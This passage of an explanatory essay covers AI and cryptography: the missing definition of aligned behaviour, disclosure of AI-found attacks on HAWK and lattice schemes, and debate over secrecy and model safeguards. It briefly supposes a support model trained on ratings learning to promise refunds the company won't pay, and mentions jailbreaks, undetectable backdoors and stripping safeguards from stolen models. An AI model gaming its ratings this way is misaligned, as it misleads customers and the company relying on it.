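A harder problem, which the MIT course lists among its open difficulties, is that aligned behaviour has no exact definition. A definition of "doing what humans want" would have to remain valid when a model is optimised for it, and as models become more capable. Suppose a company defines a good support agent as one that customers rate highly. This may work well for human staff, but a model trained to maximise ratings could learn to promise refunds that the company won't pay. An attacker in the encryption game also looks for loopholes, but a win in that game is very close to the harm users fear.

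Cryptography also once lacked a formal definition of its goal, which gives some reason for optimism about AI security. Goldwasser recalled the Crypto conference of 1981 as informal, and its subject as more an art than a science. Semantic security, a short definition of secrecy, followed a year later. Good behaviour may not have such a short definition. Debate and Dongol's reference agent are two ways to do without one.

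Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, argued in a 2025 essay that companies and governments are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while they can see that it has a serious unsolved problem. Solving such a problem therefore brings the release forward. Problems that are hard to notice or explain, such as how an AI should reason about moral questions that people haven't settled, don't delay the release, so they may still be unsolved when the system comes out. Data leaks and jailbreaks are easy to see, so by this argument, work on them could do little good or even some harm.

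Dai's premise doesn't fit jailbreaks well, because companies have sold chatbots for years without solving the jailbreak problem. Security also protects other safety work, since a thief who copies a model can train away its safeguards. Dai recommends making hidden problems visible, which impossibility proofs can do. For example, before 2022, a buyer might have assumed that a thorough inspection would find any backdoor. Still, none of this shows that cryptographic methods can solve the problems Dai worries about most.

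### Open competitions and published attacks

AI researchers could also copy the public competitions that NIST uses to choose new cryptographic standards, in which anyone may attack the candidates. The first competition for quantum-resistant schemes drew 82 submissions in 2017. One of them, SIKE, survived for years before researchers broke it in about an hour on a laptop. In machine learning competitions, entrants usually try to get the highest score on a fixed test, and nobody has much reason to attack the winner.

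Smaller published challenges also help, because they let people discover weak settings in an encryption scheme before somebody uses them. In 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered prizes for breaking versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme from 1978. Saarinen (2026) reports in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that the highest level anyone had broken by the deadline was 83. Saarinen later used AI models to develop an attack that solved five higher levels, including level 252, which took about six minutes on a laptop. The levels measure only how long a naive search would take, and the attack depends on unusual settings, so it doesn't break the standard version of McEliece.

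Open publication also exposes false alarms. Schneier (2024) reports in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that on 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper describing a quantum attack on lattice problems. Eight days later, two readers independently found an error that Chen could not repair.

When an attack could harm users, researchers normally practise coordinated disclosure, which means they warn those affected and agree on a publication date. Carlini and colleagues did this in AI security before publishing their extraction of a layer from OpenAI's models.

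### HAWK from June to July 2026

On 14 May 2026, NIST announced the nine candidates for the third round of its competition for additional signature schemes. They included HAWK, and NIST encouraged further study of HAWK's relatively new assumption. In June, Anthropic privately sent HAWK's designers its attack on the scheme.

Other researchers were working on HAWK in public at the same time. On 25 June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that would recover keys in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions about numbers held. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of AI models. If the paper was right, doubling the dimension should have multiplied the number of attempts by about eight. When Saarinen doubled it from 8 to 16, a closely related quantity rose from 242 to 87,330, a factor of about 360. Saarinen published this finding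 on 5 July, and Nelson and colleagues revised their paper the same day to acknowledge an error.

Straznickas and Weis (2026) described Anthropic's attack on HAWK in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, which appeared on the cryptographers' own preprint archive on 28 July. Anthropic announced the result on NIST's public mailing list at the same time and thanked the HAWK team for helping to verify it. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic didn't specify in the announcement whether the team had checked the proof, run the code or both. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

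Nobody used HAWK to protect real data, so the weeks of secrecy did little for users. The secrecy gave the designers time to check the attack before they had to respond in public, but outside researchers kept studying HAWK without knowing about the best attack on it.

Cryptographers disagreed about how much the AI had achieved. Cong Ling, a co-author of the failed attack, wrote to the NIST forum that AI had "beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and that his team had been too slow. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, was more reserved. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas recalls three or four earlier attacks that came very close, and says a human reached similar results later the same week. Ducas considers finding the right direction harder than taking the last step. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can be the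 first to complete an attack that builds on people's earlier work.

### The lattice papers and the review group

Anthropic handled its November lattice papers similarly, but this time the news leaked. The papers' main result is a quantum algorithm that has no practical effect on current standards. On 16 November, Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers. It also disclosed them at an invitation-only meeting at MIT, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*.

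Rumours spread over the following days. On 26 November, *Nature* published an article about a possible breakthrough. A day later, Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical result was coming but would not endanger systems in use. Some people nevertheless speculated that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase responded that no public information supported this.

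Early on Sunday, 29 November, Steve Weis of Anthropic posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group named 21 well-known cryptographers on the site and promised a statement. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement.

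The next day, two members of Congress requested a classified briefing, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic published the papers a few hours later, and the group released its assessment.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) advises organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption and to choose the highest security level they can support. It also recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and building systems so that their owners can replace a broken scheme quickly. The group asks AI companies to report which schemes resisted attack and how much effort they put into attacking each one.

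Much of the criticism concerned the silence before publication. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received an early copy, reassured cryptocurrency owners on X. The Block quotes him asking why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to individuals. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that experts also complained of undue panic in boardrooms.

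In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) blames commentators more than Anthropic and praises the review group, but finds it ironic that announcing a group meant to calm people helped to alarm them. A short public statement on 16 November explaining that no system in use was at risk might have prevented most of the rumours. But the reviewers had not yet worked out what resources the attack would require, so an early reassurance could have been wrong.

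The group's independence is also open to question. Its members serve in a personal capacity, but several saw the results two weeks early, and Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* describes the group as having worked with Anthropic. IT之家's *松口气* (2026) lists among the members Vadim Lyubashevsky, who helped design both standards under discussion. Few people without such ties could have judged the algorithm in two weeks. Because the papers are public, others can check the group's conclusion, and researchers at Cloudflare reached a similar one the day after publication. At launch, the group's website didn't explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

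### Findings that stay secret

Outsiders cannot check the discoveries behind the NSA's warning of 2 December. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical and don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They say the public faces no immediate threat.

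They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned. US government agencies have until the end of 2030 to start using quantum-resistant key exchange on their most important systems, and until 2035 for the rest.

Secrecy gives organisations time to replace the affected schemes, but it can't protect data that attackers have already copied. Unlike a software flaw, this exposure can't be fixed with an update. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

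*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. There is a precedent in differential cryptanalysis, which IBM's designers of the cipher DES knew about by 1974 and kept secret at the NSA's request. Biham and Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. Several companies are now training models that can do this kind of mathematics, so a secret may last a much shorter time.

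Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards could hinder academics who test the same schemes to improve them. Saarinen compares the limits on closed models to the US government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s, and wants powerful open models for this research. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had asked AI companies in November to give academic cryptographers access to their most capable models.
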